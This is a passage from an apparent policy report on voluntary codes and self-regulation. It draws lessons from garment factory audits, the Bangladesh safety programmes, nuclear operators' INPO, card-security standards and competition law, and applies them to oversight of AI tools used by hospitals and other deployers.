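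Companies can more safely choose an easier label when buyers treat all labels as equal. In its newsletter, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (2009) pressed the US Green Building Council to let SFI wood earn points under its LEED scheme, and named several other rating systems that already accepted more than one forest label. SFI's president argued that builders should have a choice. The argument has some merit, because a strict label that few forests can earn will not change many of them. But a builder who gets the same points for either label has no reason to pay more for wood from the stricter scheme.

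The same applies to hospitals choosing between AI seals from the Joint Commission and URAC. Patients are even less likely to compare these seals than shoppers are to compare paper labels, so an insurer or a large employer would have to do what Home Depot did.

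## What did factory codes and audits change in clothing production?

Clothing brands can threaten to buy elsewhere, as Home Depot did with Chile's timber companies. Even so, routine audits seem to have changed fairly little in clothing factories, partly because many showed auditors false records. Factories in Bangladesh made far more repairs after the Rana Plaza building collapsed in 2013 and brands began to act together. Companies ran one of the two main repair programmes there without unions, and a randomised experiment in that programme found a small improvement in safety.

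### How a clothing code works

A clothing brand usually buys from factories it doesn't own, so its code mostly sets rules for other companies. Sarosh Kuruvilla, a labour researcher at Cornell University, describes the usual system in *Private regulation of labor standards in global supply chains* (2021). The brand writes rules on matters such as pay, hours and safety, generally based on international labour conventions. Auditors visit the factory to check whether it follows the rules. The brand is then supposed to reward factories that comply and penalise or drop those that don't.

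For example, a brand's code might limit the working week to 60 hours. An auditor spends two days at a shirt factory, compares time cards with production records, talks to some workers and finds that many of them work 72 hours. The factory promises to hire more people. The auditor can't make it keep the promise, so what happens next depends on whether the brand follows up, helps the factory, or moves its orders elsewhere.

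Several kinds of organisation run such schemes. Nike and many other brands have their own codes. Trade associations founded two of the best-known shared schemes. A US clothing manufacturers' association started Worldwide Responsible Accredited Production (WRAP), and a European association of importers and retailers started the Business Social Compliance Initiative (BSCI). Businesses share control of mixed bodies, such as the Fair Wear Foundation, with unions and campaign groups.

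WRAP and BSCI are the factory codes most similar to the association codes for AI, but researchers have learned more about brands' codes and about auditing in general. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits by one large auditing firm. Only 751 followed a shared protocol such as WRAP's or BSCI's, and the study found no evidence that auditors recorded more or fewer violations in these than in the rest.

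### Did conditions improve?

In *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (2007), Richard Locke, Fei Qin and Alberto Brause analyzed audits of more than 800 Nike suppliers in 51 countries. They concluded that monitoring alone had achieved little, even though Nike had spent heavily on it. Conditions seemed to improve much more where suppliers also got help with scheduling their work and improving quality.

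Scheduling matters because some violations start with bad planning. If a factory discovers a week before delivery that half its shirts have crooked collars, its workers will probably stay late to fix them, even if that breaks the code's overtime limit.

Locke, Greg Distelhorst and Jens Hainmueller later tested this idea by following more than 300 factories in eleven countries while Nike promoted lean manufacturing, a way of organising production to reduce waste and defects. Violations of labour standards, mostly on wages and hours, fell by 15 percentage points more at factories that adopted it than at other factories. Health and safety didn't improve, perhaps because reorganising a sewing line can reduce overtime without adding a fire exit.

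Kuruvilla's team at Cornell studied a much larger set of factories, using about 40,000 audits in clothing and other industries. The team found that the average number of violations per audit hardly changed between 2011 and 2018, as quoted in Labor Solutions' *Are audits effective in reducing risks?* (2021).

The average could stay flat even as individual factories improved, if brands kept adding new factories with poor conditions. Short and colleagues, using another firm's audits, found that violations fell as auditors returned to the same factory. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. Auditors recorded about 0.9 fewer violations in a factory's second audit than in its first, and about 2.8 fewer in its fourth. Some factories had probably fixed problems, but others may have learned what to hide from auditors.

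The Cornell data suggest that hiding was common. Judd and Kuruvilla's *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working* (The Conversation, 2020) reports that about 45% of 40,458 audits relied on false or unreliable information. The figure for clothing factories alone was 41%, according to the Toronto Star's *Inspections were designed to help, but garment workers' plight 'worse than ever'*. The unreliable audits recorded shorter working hours and much better compliance with wage laws than the reliable ones.

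Riles (2021), in *Why do labor standards in global supply chains fail to improve?*, reviews Kuruvilla's book and highlights its account of Chinese consultants whom factories pay to coach them to pass audits. Rising scores among a brand's suppliers may therefore reflect better factories or better coaching. Riles also notes Kuruvilla's finding that a factory's audit score did not predict how well it complied with the code.

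Factories might put less effort into appearances if buyers rewarded them for real improvements. Amengual, Distelhorst and Tobin (2019) compared audit records with purchase orders at a clothing and equipment retailer that had a strong reputation for looking after workers. The retailer persuaded some factories to improve and stopped buying from some of the worst. But factories did not get more orders when they improved and, if anything, tended to get more when they got worse.

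If a retailer enforces its code by dropping only the worst factories, the code puts pressure on those factories but almost none on mediocre ones. Suppose the retailer drops only factories that work more than 80 hours a week, and a factory would have to spend $40,000 a year to cut its working week from 70 hours to 60. The factory keeps its orders either way, so improving leaves it $40,000 a year worse off.

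Codes sometimes have stronger results. Kuruvilla's book also describes a home products retailer whose suppliers made remarkable progress in a short time. He recommends giving the staff who check labour conditions more money and more say over where the company buys.

### How much depends on the auditor

An audit's result also depends on who carries it out and who pays. Short and colleagues measured this by comparing audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories don't affect the comparison. The auditing firm chose its teams mainly by language and availability, so stricter auditors are unlikely to have been assigned the worse factories.

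| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations recorded (average 6.5) |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent pays, not the buyer | 0.6 fewer |
| Someone on the team has audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| A team of women, not of men | 0.35 more |
| A mixed team, not one of men only | Nearly 0.5 more |
| The best-trained auditor has taken one more training course | 0.14 more |
| The visit is unannounced | 0.2 more, but this could be chance |

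These small differences can add up. A returning all-male team paid by the factory would record roughly 1.4 fewer violations than a new, mixed-gender team paid by the buyer. That gap is about a fifth of the average number of violations, and a brand comparing two suppliers could easily mistake it for a difference between the factories.

Returning auditors may record fewer violations because they grow friendly with the managers or keep checking the same things as last time. But teams whose longest-serving member had more years in the job recorded more violations, although each extra year added fewer.

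Factories often pay for their own audits, so the effect of payment matters. Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022) cites a study of a large supplier to 70 brands. The supplier had to pay its auditors itself in nearly half of cases, and its audits cost between $645 and $3,700. Auditors told Human Rights Watch that clients had asked them to delete findings or to leave serious ones out of the written report.

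Even an honest auditor will miss what workers are afraid to mention. ELEVATE, a large auditing firm, surveyed workers in Bangladesh, and 30% said they had experienced or witnessed sexual harassment. Over the same period, its auditors reported inhumane treatment, a category that includes harassment, in 0.18% of cases. The two figures measure slightly different things, but differences in definition can't plausibly explain such a large gap. ELEVATE acknowledged that social audits are not designed to detect such abuses.

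### A certificate weeks before a fire

In September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises textile factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 workers. Some died because the emergency exits were locked and the windows barred. Short and colleagues point out that auditors had certified weeks earlier that the factory met SA8000, a standard for working conditions that prohibits these hazards.

A respected nonprofit wrote SA8000, so industry influence over the text can't explain the failure. Its rules on exits could have saved lives if the factory had followed them. The certificate may even have made the building more dangerous, if a buyer relied on it instead of sending someone to inspect the building.

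We can't infer from one disaster how often certificates are wrong, but other audited factories have had disasters too. On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed at least 1,138 people. Human Rights Watch notes that auditors had visited factories in the building. Labour auditors who check payslips and fire extinguishers usually aren't qualified to judge whether a building is structurally sound.

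### Two programmes for the same problem

Within months of the collapse, brands set up two programmes that sent engineers into Bangladeshi factories. The Accord on Fire and Building Safety was a legally binding agreement between brands and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety was a coalition of companies, mostly American, and no union signed its founding agreement.

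| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, by 2018 | More than 180 | Almost 30 |
| Who signed | Brands and two global union federations | Companies |
| Could unions take a brand to arbitration? | Yes | No |
| Reported repairs | 91% of defects from first inspections, by January 2023 | 90% of repair plans, by 2018 |
| What followed | A national safety council and new binding agreements | Closed in 2018 |

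The membership figures come from the Garment Supply Chain Governance Project's *Interim Report* (2018). According to the report, both programmes combined inspections with promises that brands would keep buying from Bangladesh. A factory owner is more likely to pay for a new staircase if the brands will still be buying when it is finished. But owners who refused to make repairs could lose every brand in the programme, a bigger threat than losing one.

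The Alliance's repair rate, reported in The Financial Express' *Multinational renovation push after Rana plaza tragedy*, looks almost the same as the Accord's, reported in The Daily Star's *10 years after Rana Plaza disaster* (2023). The two rates are not directly comparable because they date from different years and the programmes covered different sets of factories. Some factories also supplied brands in both programmes, so pressure from one could raise the other's repair rate. Still, these figures don't suggest that the company-run programme failed.

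A factory with a 91% repair rate can still be dangerous. If it fixes 46 of 50 defects, its rate is 92%, but the remaining four might include the sprinklers. According to the Daily Star, only 326 of the Accord's factories were fully compliant when it handed over more than 1,700 of them to a national body, the RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council. Around 500 were fully compliant by April 2023.

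The RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) covers 156,325 defects found in 1,773 factories up to 30 June 2026. Inspectors had confirmed repairs to 81% of these defects. This is lower than the 2023 figure, but the council changed its method in January 2026, so the fall doesn't mean that factories have become less safe.

| Type of defect | Repairs confirmed by inspectors, June 2026 |
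|---|---|
| Electrical | 92% |
| Exits and escape routes | 75% |
| Structural | 74% |
| Fire alarms and detectors | 55% |
| Sprinklers and other fire suppression | 52% |

Factories have generally finished more of the electrical work than the alarm and sprinkler work, which can require new equipment throughout a building. The figure for alarms is only about one percentage point higher than in the council's March data. For exits, factories report that another 14% of repairs are ready for inspection. More than 13 years after Rana Plaza, they still haven't reported fixing about 2,800 other exit defects, although inspectors found some of these recently.

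The council publishes inspection reports and repair plans for individual factories, while most brands keep their audit reports private. A union or a journalist can therefore look up a factory and ask why a repair, such as clearing blocked stairs, is still unfinished.

We can't tell from these figures how many lives either programme saved. Factories might have made some repairs anyway, because the government had also tightened the law and buyers everywhere were nervous. But government enforcement was probably a weak substitute for the programmes. Transparency International Bangladesh said in 2023 that government inspections had halved in a year and that bribery made their quality doubtful.

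### An experiment inside the company-run programme

The clearest evidence on what buyers' enforcement added comes from the Alliance. In 2013 Bangladesh amended its labour law to require factories to have safety committees of workers and managers. Brands then agreed with the government to help enforce the new safety rules for five years (International Growth Centre, *Improving labour standards*).

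In *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, the economist Laura Boudreau tested this enforcement with 29 multinational clothing companies and 84 factories that supplied them. The Alliance enforced the committee rule at 41 factories chosen at random, and she compared these with the other 43. The random choice guards against selection effects. The law applied to all 84 factories, so the difference between the two groups is an estimate of what the buyers' enforcement added to the law, or its additionality.

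Boudreau's *Multinational enforcement of labour laws* found that enforcement made factories comply significantly better with the law. Safety also showed a small but statistically significant improvement, on indicators that included physical conditions and workers' awareness of hazards. There was no sign that factories became much less efficient.

According to a 2020 summary of the study, the average gains came from the better-managed factories. Badly managed factories improved neither their compliance nor their safety, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. If a committee reports a blocked exit every month and the manager ignores it, workers may learn only that reporting is pointless.

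Boudreau's experiment is good evidence that a company-run programme can change what happens inside a workplace. But it tested only one rule, which was already law. It can't show whether the Alliance's building repairs went further than the Accord's, or whether either programme would have worked as well with a voluntary code and no legislation behind it.

### What made factories change

Binding terms probably matter most after the public has lost interest. A brand that joins a voluntary programme in the week of a disaster can leave quietly two years later, when its suppliers still have half the work to do. Under the Accord, unions could take a brand to arbitration. The agreement has also lasted, and its successor, the International Accord, says that 300 brands have signed, the most so far, and that they buy from more than 2,000 factories in Bangladesh and Pakistan.

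But a contract binds only the companies that sign it. When brands and unions renewed the Pakistan agreement, effective January 2026, four brands that buy from the country, including Hugo Boss and LPP, indicated they wouldn't sign, according to IndustriALL's *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord*. In Boudreau's experiment, the Alliance achieved improvements without a union's signature, so some kinds of improvement don't require a binding agreement with unions.

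In both programmes buyers acted together, whereas the retailer in Amengual and colleagues' study acted alone. A factory owner can ignore complaints from a brand that buys 5% of the factory's output and sell to someone else, but could lose all the factory's business if twenty such brands threaten to leave together. The threat works best when buyers also reward improvement with orders, since a factory that expects to lose its customers anyway has no reason to buy fire doors.

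Workers are in the building every day, so they can report problems that an auditor never sees. A separate Cornell analysis, cited by Judd and Kuruvilla, found that compliance with labour and safety laws rose significantly where workers could bargain with managers. The Accord also lets workers complain about hazards directly to the programme. These complaints are useful even if inspectors are excellent, because a manager can lock an exit after an inspection.

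Repairs also cost money, and some Bangladeshi factories are financially weak and struggle to borrow. Short and colleagues note that many global retailers agreed to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on fire safety and structural work at their Bangladeshi suppliers. Without such help, a strict rule may close a factory or push its owner to cheat. A factory that buys a $100,000 sprinkler system might otherwise have spent the money on wages, and a brand that demands the sprinklers while asking for cheaper shirts makes the choice harder.

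These features were introduced together, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. Boudreau's study isolates the effect of enforcement by buyers, but no similar experiment has tested arbitration or money for repairs.

### When the buyer is the weaker party

Clothing codes depend on a strong buyer and a supplier that needs its orders. With AI, the buyer is often the weaker party and depends on the supplier. A rural hospital that buys a diagnostic tool from a large software company may account for a tiny fraction of that company's sales. If the hospital asks for error rates by age group and the vendor refuses, the hospital can cancel the contract, but that may hurt the hospital more than the vendor, especially if the tool is part of its patient records system and would take a year to replace.

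Some deployers have the kind of power over AI suppliers that clothing brands have over factories. A national insurer that sends most of its water-damage claims to a small AI company could demand an audit and expect to get one. A start-up that sells to three hospital networks needs to keep all three.

Weaker deployers could band together, as clothing buyers did in the Bangladesh programmes. An association of 500 hospitals might agree on the test results that every vendor must supply, and a vendor would find it harder to refuse 500 hospitals than one. Members would have to give up tools they like, and competition law may limit what they can agree to boycott.

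A code for AI deployers must also change how the deployer itself behaves. Like a factory, a hospital that uses AI knows when the auditor is coming, keeps the records and can prepare its staff for the questions. The lessons about auditors apply to deployers more easily than those about buyers. An association could send different auditors each time, pay them from a common fund, and ask nurses in private whether anyone really checks the AI's advice.

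## What can an association do to a member that ignores its code?

An auditor who finds that nurses never check an AI tool's advice can only report it. The association then has to decide what to do, but its options are limited because a member that dislikes a penalty can leave. The strictest systems of self-regulation rely on an outsider that members can't avoid so easily, such as an insurer, a regulator or a bank.

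### From a quiet word to a regulator

Associations can start gently and become stricter. Most of the stricter steps also cost the association something.

| Step | Cost to the firm | Cost to the association |
|---|---|---|
| Private advice | Time spent fixing the problem | Time and expertise |
| Comparison with peers | Embarrassment in front of rivals | Collecting figures that members trust |
| Publicity | Lost customers, awkward questions | Bad press for the whole industry, perhaps a libel suit |
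| Loss of a badge | Whatever the badge was worth | Certification fees |
| Fine | The fine | Legal costs, and perhaps the member's resignation |
| Expulsion | All the benefits of membership | The member's fees, and any influence over it |
| Referral to a regulator | An investigation, perhaps a legal penalty | Members' trust, so they may share less information |

Private advice makes sense as a first step, since some members don't know how to follow the rule they broke. But an association also has a financial reason to stop there. Suppose its largest member pays $300,000 a year in fees and its smallest members pay $5,000 each. Expelling the largest would cost it as much as expelling 60 of the smallest. It will be tempted to enforce the code against small firms, even if the large one uses AI on far more people.

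An association that publicly names a careless member may also damage the careful ones, because firms in an industry share a reputation. This helps explain why associations prefer to deal with breaches quietly. *Policing Pollution* (1994), a study of Responsible Care in Australia, reports critics' complaint that punishment under self-regulation is "secret and mild".

A firm expelled from its association can usually stay in business. The forestry companies that left their association in 1996 could carry on logging. In 2023 the British drug industry's association suspended Novo Nordisk, one of the world's largest drug companies, for two years over serious breaches of its code. The suspension was embarrassing and showed that an association can punish a big member, but doctors could still prescribe Novo Nordisk's drugs.

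Referral to a regulator works even if a firm doesn't value its membership. For example, BBB National Programs runs a US scheme that reviews advertising, and it can refer companies to the government if they refuse to cooperate. But a regulator can act only if the firm may have broken a law. A hospital that ignores its code by never convening its AI committee probably hasn't broken one.

### What competition law allows

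Members of an association often compete with one another, so they could use a joint penalty to get rid of a rival. Suppose ten insurers expel an eleventh, saying it uses AI to settle claims with too little human review. The eleventh may have been careless, or the others may just have wanted to remove a cheaper competitor.

The leading US case on expulsion involves Northwest Wholesale Stationers, a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers. In 1978 its members expelled Pacific Stationery without an explanation or a hearing. Pacific sued, arguing that the expulsion was a group boycott and therefore automatically illegal.

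In 1985 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument. It held that courts should not presume such an expulsion illegal unless the group has market power or controls something that firms need in order to compete. Otherwise they should weigh the expulsion's likely effects on competition. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative at the same prices as members. It lost a yearly rebate, which had been about $10,000 in a year when its sales were about $7.6 million.

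The Court also held that competition law does not itself require a hearing. Whether a boycott or expulsion is legal under that law does not depend on whether the association followed a fair procedure.

Associations are in an awkward position, because expelling a member is legally safest when it does the member little harm. If health insurers paid only for scans from facilities with an AI accreditation, losing that accreditation could close a radiology business, so the accreditor would need much stronger grounds for withdrawing it.

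The US Federal Trade Commission warns associations that rules restraining competition among members are generally illegal unless they serve a legitimate purpose. It challenged a skating coaches' association that banned members from recruiting each other's students. The association agreed to drop the broad ban but could keep narrow limits where a skater's safety might justify them, such as during a lesson.

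An association cannot justify every rule on safety grounds, however. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended as a protection against unsafe work. By the same reasoning, an association could probably defend a rule requiring hospitals to test their AI tools, but not one setting a minimum price for AI-assisted scans.

EU law puts more weight on procedure. The International Skating Union could impose severe penalties on athletes who took part in competitions it had not authorised. The Court of Justice of the European Union says in *The rules of the International Skating Union on the prior authorisation* (2023) that these rules were unlawful because nothing guaranteed that they were transparent, objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate. The skating union also organises competitions, so it was punishing athletes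 for working with its rivals. An AI association that doesn't compete with its members would look less suspicious, but it would still be wise to meet the same four tests.

Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, an agreement on a standard normally raises no competition concern if anyone in the market can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, access to the standard is fair and nobody has to comply. A code that members must follow or face expulsion doesn't meet the last condition. It may still be lawful, but the association should be ready to justify the code's effects.

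US associations have had less official guidance since December 2024, when the government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026, the FTC and the Department of Justice asked for comments on what should replace them. The agencies were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In a joint letter, the Investment Company Institute (2026), which represents investment funds, asked the agencies to clarify that a trade association's involvement raises no additional concerns.

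The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked competition experts about a much riskier arrangement, an agreement among AI developers to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons. Most opposed a legal exemption but thought official guidance would help. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. A code that requires hospitals to test their AI tools restrains competition far less than an agreement to delay products, so the gap in guidance is a weak reason for having no penalties.

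An association is in a good position to expel a hospital if it published the rule in advance and has enforced it against large and small members alike. It should also show the hospital the evidence, let it reply, and offer an appeal to people who don't compete with the hospital. A first breach might justify a deadline to fix the problem, with expulsion only if the hospital misses it.

### Why the banks' climate alliance ended

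Legal pressure can weaken an association before any court rules against it. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a UN-backed group launched in 2021, asked banks to align their lending with net-zero emissions by 2050. At its peak it had nearly 150 members, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). It closed in October 2025 after its members voted to shut it down.

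Political and legal pressure from the US probably set off the departures. AFP reports that the alliance had been losing members since late 2024, after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Slaughter and May's *Does antitrust law stand in the way of Net Zero Alliances?* lists six large US banks, including JP Morgan and Goldman Sachs, that left within about a month. Jessop (2025) reported for Reuters that some US lawmakers alleged that membership broke competition law.

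Texas had also brought a competition case about coal investment against the asset manager BlackRock in November 2024. The lawyers Kim, Keyte and Zhang warned their bank clients that this case and new federal leadership had raised the legal risk of belonging to a climate alliance. A judge allowed the Texas case to proceed in August 2025, the same month the alliance paused its work. But the case was about asset managers, so it did not settle whether the banks had done anything illegal.

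Most of the banks, including JP Morgan, gave no clear reason for leaving. UNEP FI (2025), the UN body that hosted the alliance, said in its notice of the August vote only that it was responding to members' input. Currency's *Banks retreat from climate change commitments* accepts that the political backlash was a major factor but argues that business mattered more. The Financial Times, as summarised in Carbon Brief's *Banking alliance folds*, mentions threats of litigation but also says members failed to meet the alliance's objectives.

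Leaving may also have been easy for the banks because they had changed little to join. *Big Banks and Asset Managers Abandon the Goal of Net Zero*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites a study which found that members had not divested from polluting sectors. The alliance's guidance on setting targets is still available, but no bank has to answer to the alliance for ignoring it.

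An AI code could meet similar resistance if it covered a politically divisive subject, such as racial bias in hiring tools. A few large employers might then leave, and an association that depended on their fees could do little to stop them.

### How nuclear operators police each other

US nuclear companies have built a much stronger system. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within months of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 because they believed one accident could ruin them all. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs, although membership is voluntary.

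INPO sends teams, which include staff lent by other utilities, to inspect its members' plants. Wallace (2011), a former utility executive, writes in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* that after a bad result, INPO can brief the plant's chief executive and ask for action. If that fails, it can go to the company's board, and its pressure can lead to a change of leadership or even a shutdown. Wallace adds that a plant's rating affects the price and extent of its insurance.

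INPO keeps its plant reports and penalties confidential, though the penalties aren't mild. Confidentiality may make staff more candid with inspectors, and it spares the industry bad publicity, but it also means that people who live near a plant can't read its report.

INPO had less influence at first. Wallace says some members challenged it during its first five years, until a review by senior executives gave it more authority. Even then it sometimes needed the regulator's help. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. For years INPO had been urging the plant's owner to improve. It then took its criticism to the company's board, and the top executives left in 1988.

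The regulator and INPO now depend on each other. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's inspections were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". A former NRC official said that the commission had in effect delegated some of its authority over training to INPO. A utility that left INPO would still have to satisfy the NRC, and its insurer would probably want an explanation. When a US commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling in 2010, its co-chairman said the body would be in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

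According to Wallace, a typical nuclear plant in the 1980s produced 63% of its maximum possible output and had seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2011 it produced 91% and had almost none. Workers' radiation exposure had fallen to about a sixth of its earlier level.

These figures have no comparison group, because every US operator joined. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, gives most of the credit to the utilities' own staff in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). However, a 1998 modelling study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, cited by Camacho, linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns.

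Utilities also had good financial reasons to improve. Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. At that price, seven a year at one plant would cost about $70 million, so a utility would want to prevent most of them even without a code.

INPO is now finding it harder to recruit newcomers. By April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit, partly because it didn't yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Strong self-regulation is also expensive. Devanney, a critic of INPO, writes that a plant's dues roughly equal its liability insurance premium, and argues that INPO pursues safety without regard to cost.

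### How card companies bind shops

The payment card industry enforces its security standard through contracts rather than peer pressure. Visa, Mastercard and three other card companies set up a council in 2006 to maintain the standard, which applies to any business that handles card data. It covers matters such as encryption, passwords and access to card numbers.

A shop that accepts cards has a contract with a bank, which has a contract with the card company. If the shop breaks the standard, the card company can charge the bank, and the bank can pass the cost on to the shop. For example, Visa collected about $13 million from two banks after criminals broke into the systems of Genesco, a shoe and clothing retailer. The banks recovered the money from Genesco, which sued Visa to get it back. In the worst case, a shop can lose the right to accept cards, which would ruin many retailers.

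Shops that accept cards must follow rules that other companies control, so those rules aren't quite an association code. But the companies have a strong reason to enforce the rules, since card fraud costs them and their banks money. Few AI codes have an enforcer that loses money when members break the code. If an employer's AI tool rejects a good applicant, for example, the applicant bears most of the loss.

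Even with these penalties, many companies don't comply all year. Verizon, which sells security assessments, examined whether companies met every requirement between their yearly validations. The share that did rose from 11% in 2012 to 55% in 2016, fell to 28% in 2019 and was 43% in 2020. Verizon did not study a random sample, and full compliance is a demanding test. If a company has 200 controls and each works 99.5% of the time, independently of the others, all 200 will work at once only about 37% of the time.

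A certificate doesn't guarantee safety here either. The retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, and thieves stole about 40 million card numbers from it that November and December. Verizon has said none of the breached companies it investigated over several years was fully compliant at the time of the breach. That is weaker evidence for the standard than it seems, because investigators who know a breach occurred will usually find a control that failed.

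### Inspectors make promises more credible

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel tested when companies keep their promises to regulate themselves. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) uses data from 1993 to 2003 on US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. Some had promised the Environmental Protection Agency that they would look for, report and fix their own violations. In return, the agency offered lower penalties.

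Facilities were more likely to keep this promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment. A manager who expects regular inspections has a lasting reason to follow the rules, while one facing a specific threat may make the promise only to end that threat.

Facilities with a history of poor compliance were also less likely to follow through, although they had the most to improve. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement. The facilities chose whether to make the promise, so hidden differences between them could explain part of the result. They also made the promise to a government agency, and one made to a trade association might be easier to break.

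Regulators may nevertheless inspect companies less once they join a code. In *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (2018), Li and Khanna compared workplace safety inspections of Responsible Care members and non-members. They focused on planned inspections because a plant's current performance doesn't trigger them. Members had fewer planned inspections, and possibly more lenient ones, but their overall chance of being inspected was no lower.

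Fewer inspections could be a sensible reward if members were safer, since inspectors could spend the time on more dangerous plants. But the evidence that Responsible Care prevented accidents is weak. A regulator that inspects a company less because it has joined a code may remove the pressure that would have made the company follow it. Nieh has cited the nuclear industry's strong safety culture to justify cutting the NRC's inspections, which creates a similar risk.

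### Who could stand behind an AI code?

AI associations can't easily copy INPO, but they could rely on outside pressure, including from consumer law. BBB National Programs notes that the FTC has acted against companies, including DoNotPay and Air AI, for unsupported claims about AI. Those cases were about what products could do, but the FTC has also pursued companies that falsely claimed to take part in privacy schemes. A deployer that advertised that it followed a code but ignored it could face a similar case.

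EU law is more explicit. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans a business from falsely telling consumers that it has signed a code. Breaking a code can also count as misleading if the business has said the code binds it, the promise it broke was firm and verifiable, and the breach is likely to affect a consumer's decision.

A vague code offers little protection under either system. An investigator can check a claim like "We test every AI tool on our own patients before using it", but "we support responsible AI" is almost impossible to disprove. CREST's charter is closer to the second. The FTC's consumer protection powers also generally don't cover nonprofits, which run many US hospitals.

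Insurers could reward deployers that follow a code, as they do in the nuclear industry. If a hospital pays $2 million a year for liability insurance and would have to spend $50,000 a year on testing its AI tools, a 2.5% discount would cover the cost. But an insurer would want evidence that the testing prevents at least that much in claims. Until then, it may charge every hospital the same or refuse to cover some uses of AI.

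Large customers could act sooner by writing a code into their contracts. A bank could require its security contractors to follow CREST's principles, and a contractor that hid its use of AI would then risk losing the contract. Governments could do the same when they buy services. This works best for deployers that sell to organisations with lawyers and auditors. Patients and job applicants can't negotiate such terms for themselves.

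For US hospitals, accreditation is probably the strongest option. If the Joint Commission moved its AI requirements from the voluntary certificate into its main accreditation, which Medicare accepts, hospitals would have much more reason to comply. It could start with a few rules that reviewers can check, such as keeping an inventory of AI tools and testing each one locally. But hospitals pay for accreditation and can choose another accreditor, so the Joint Commission would risk losing customers if it became much stricter than its rivals.

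## Who writes the AI guidance, and what do vendors gain from shaping it?

The Joint Commission wrote its hospital guidance with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose founding partners included Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Companies that sell AI to hospitals therefore had a way to influence the rules for hospitals that buy it. The guidance leaves most of the work to hospitals, but that doesn't prove vendors arranged it, because the Joint Commission accredits hospitals and has no power over vendors. In October 2025, US health officials accused CHAI of trying to build a cartel. Their concern about its conflicts of interest was reasonable, but they offered little evidence that it had shut anyone out of the market.

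### How a vendor can influence a code

The simplest way for vendors to shape AI guidance is to fund the organisation that writes it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*, some start-ups share revenue with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) instead of paying a membership fee, on terms that neither side has disclosed. Founding health systems, including Duke and the Mayo Clinic, also pledged $1.25 million. CHAI's *Membership Information* advertises sponsorships that raise a member's "visibility, influence, and engagement".

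Revenue sharing could affect what an association puts in its code. Suppose an association receives 5% of a partner's sales, and its code tells hospitals to monitor their AI tools. If 200 hospitals each buy $100,000 of the partner's monitoring software, the association earns $1 million. It then has a financial reason not to tell small hospitals that a spreadsheet would be enough.

Vendors can also join the groups that draft the rules. In 2024, the leaders of CHAI's first working group on generative AI were a university hospital's chief AI officer and the chief technology officer of Abridge, which sells software that writes up doctors' notes (Coalition for Health AI, 2024). The head of healthcare at Google and YouTube co-chaired CHAI's advisory board for patients and communities. By October 2025, CHAI had about 15 working groups, with leaders from companies such as Amazon, Intel, Oracle and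 Microsoft, according to Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates*.

Staff time also affects who writes the guidance. CHAI's groups meet every week or two, with 15 to 80 experts at each meeting (Coalition for Health AI, *CHAI Releases 2025 Impact Report Showcasing Key Milestones and Member Community*, 2026). Three hours a week of meetings and drafting adds up to about 150 hours a year. A large software company can assign a policy specialist, but a rural hospital might have to send the person who keeps its computers running. The company is then more likely to write the first draft, while everyone else debates its wording.

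Finally, vendors know things about their products that the others drafting the guidance don't. If a vendor says it can't report error rates by age group, a hospital may suspect the vendor doesn't want to, but will struggle to prove it.

### What a self-interested vendor would ask for

A vendor that cared only about profit would want the hospital to monitor the tool and answer for the tool's mistakes. It would want to disclose little and face few audits. It would also want rules that its own product already meets but smaller rivals can't afford to meet.

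For example, a code might tell hospitals to buy only tools tested at five hospitals. If the tests cost $400,000, a company with $200 million in yearly sales would spend 0.2% of its sales on them, while a start-up with $2 million would spend 20%. The large company would gain from the rule, but patients might too, since a tool that works in one hospital can fail in another.

### What the texts give each side to do

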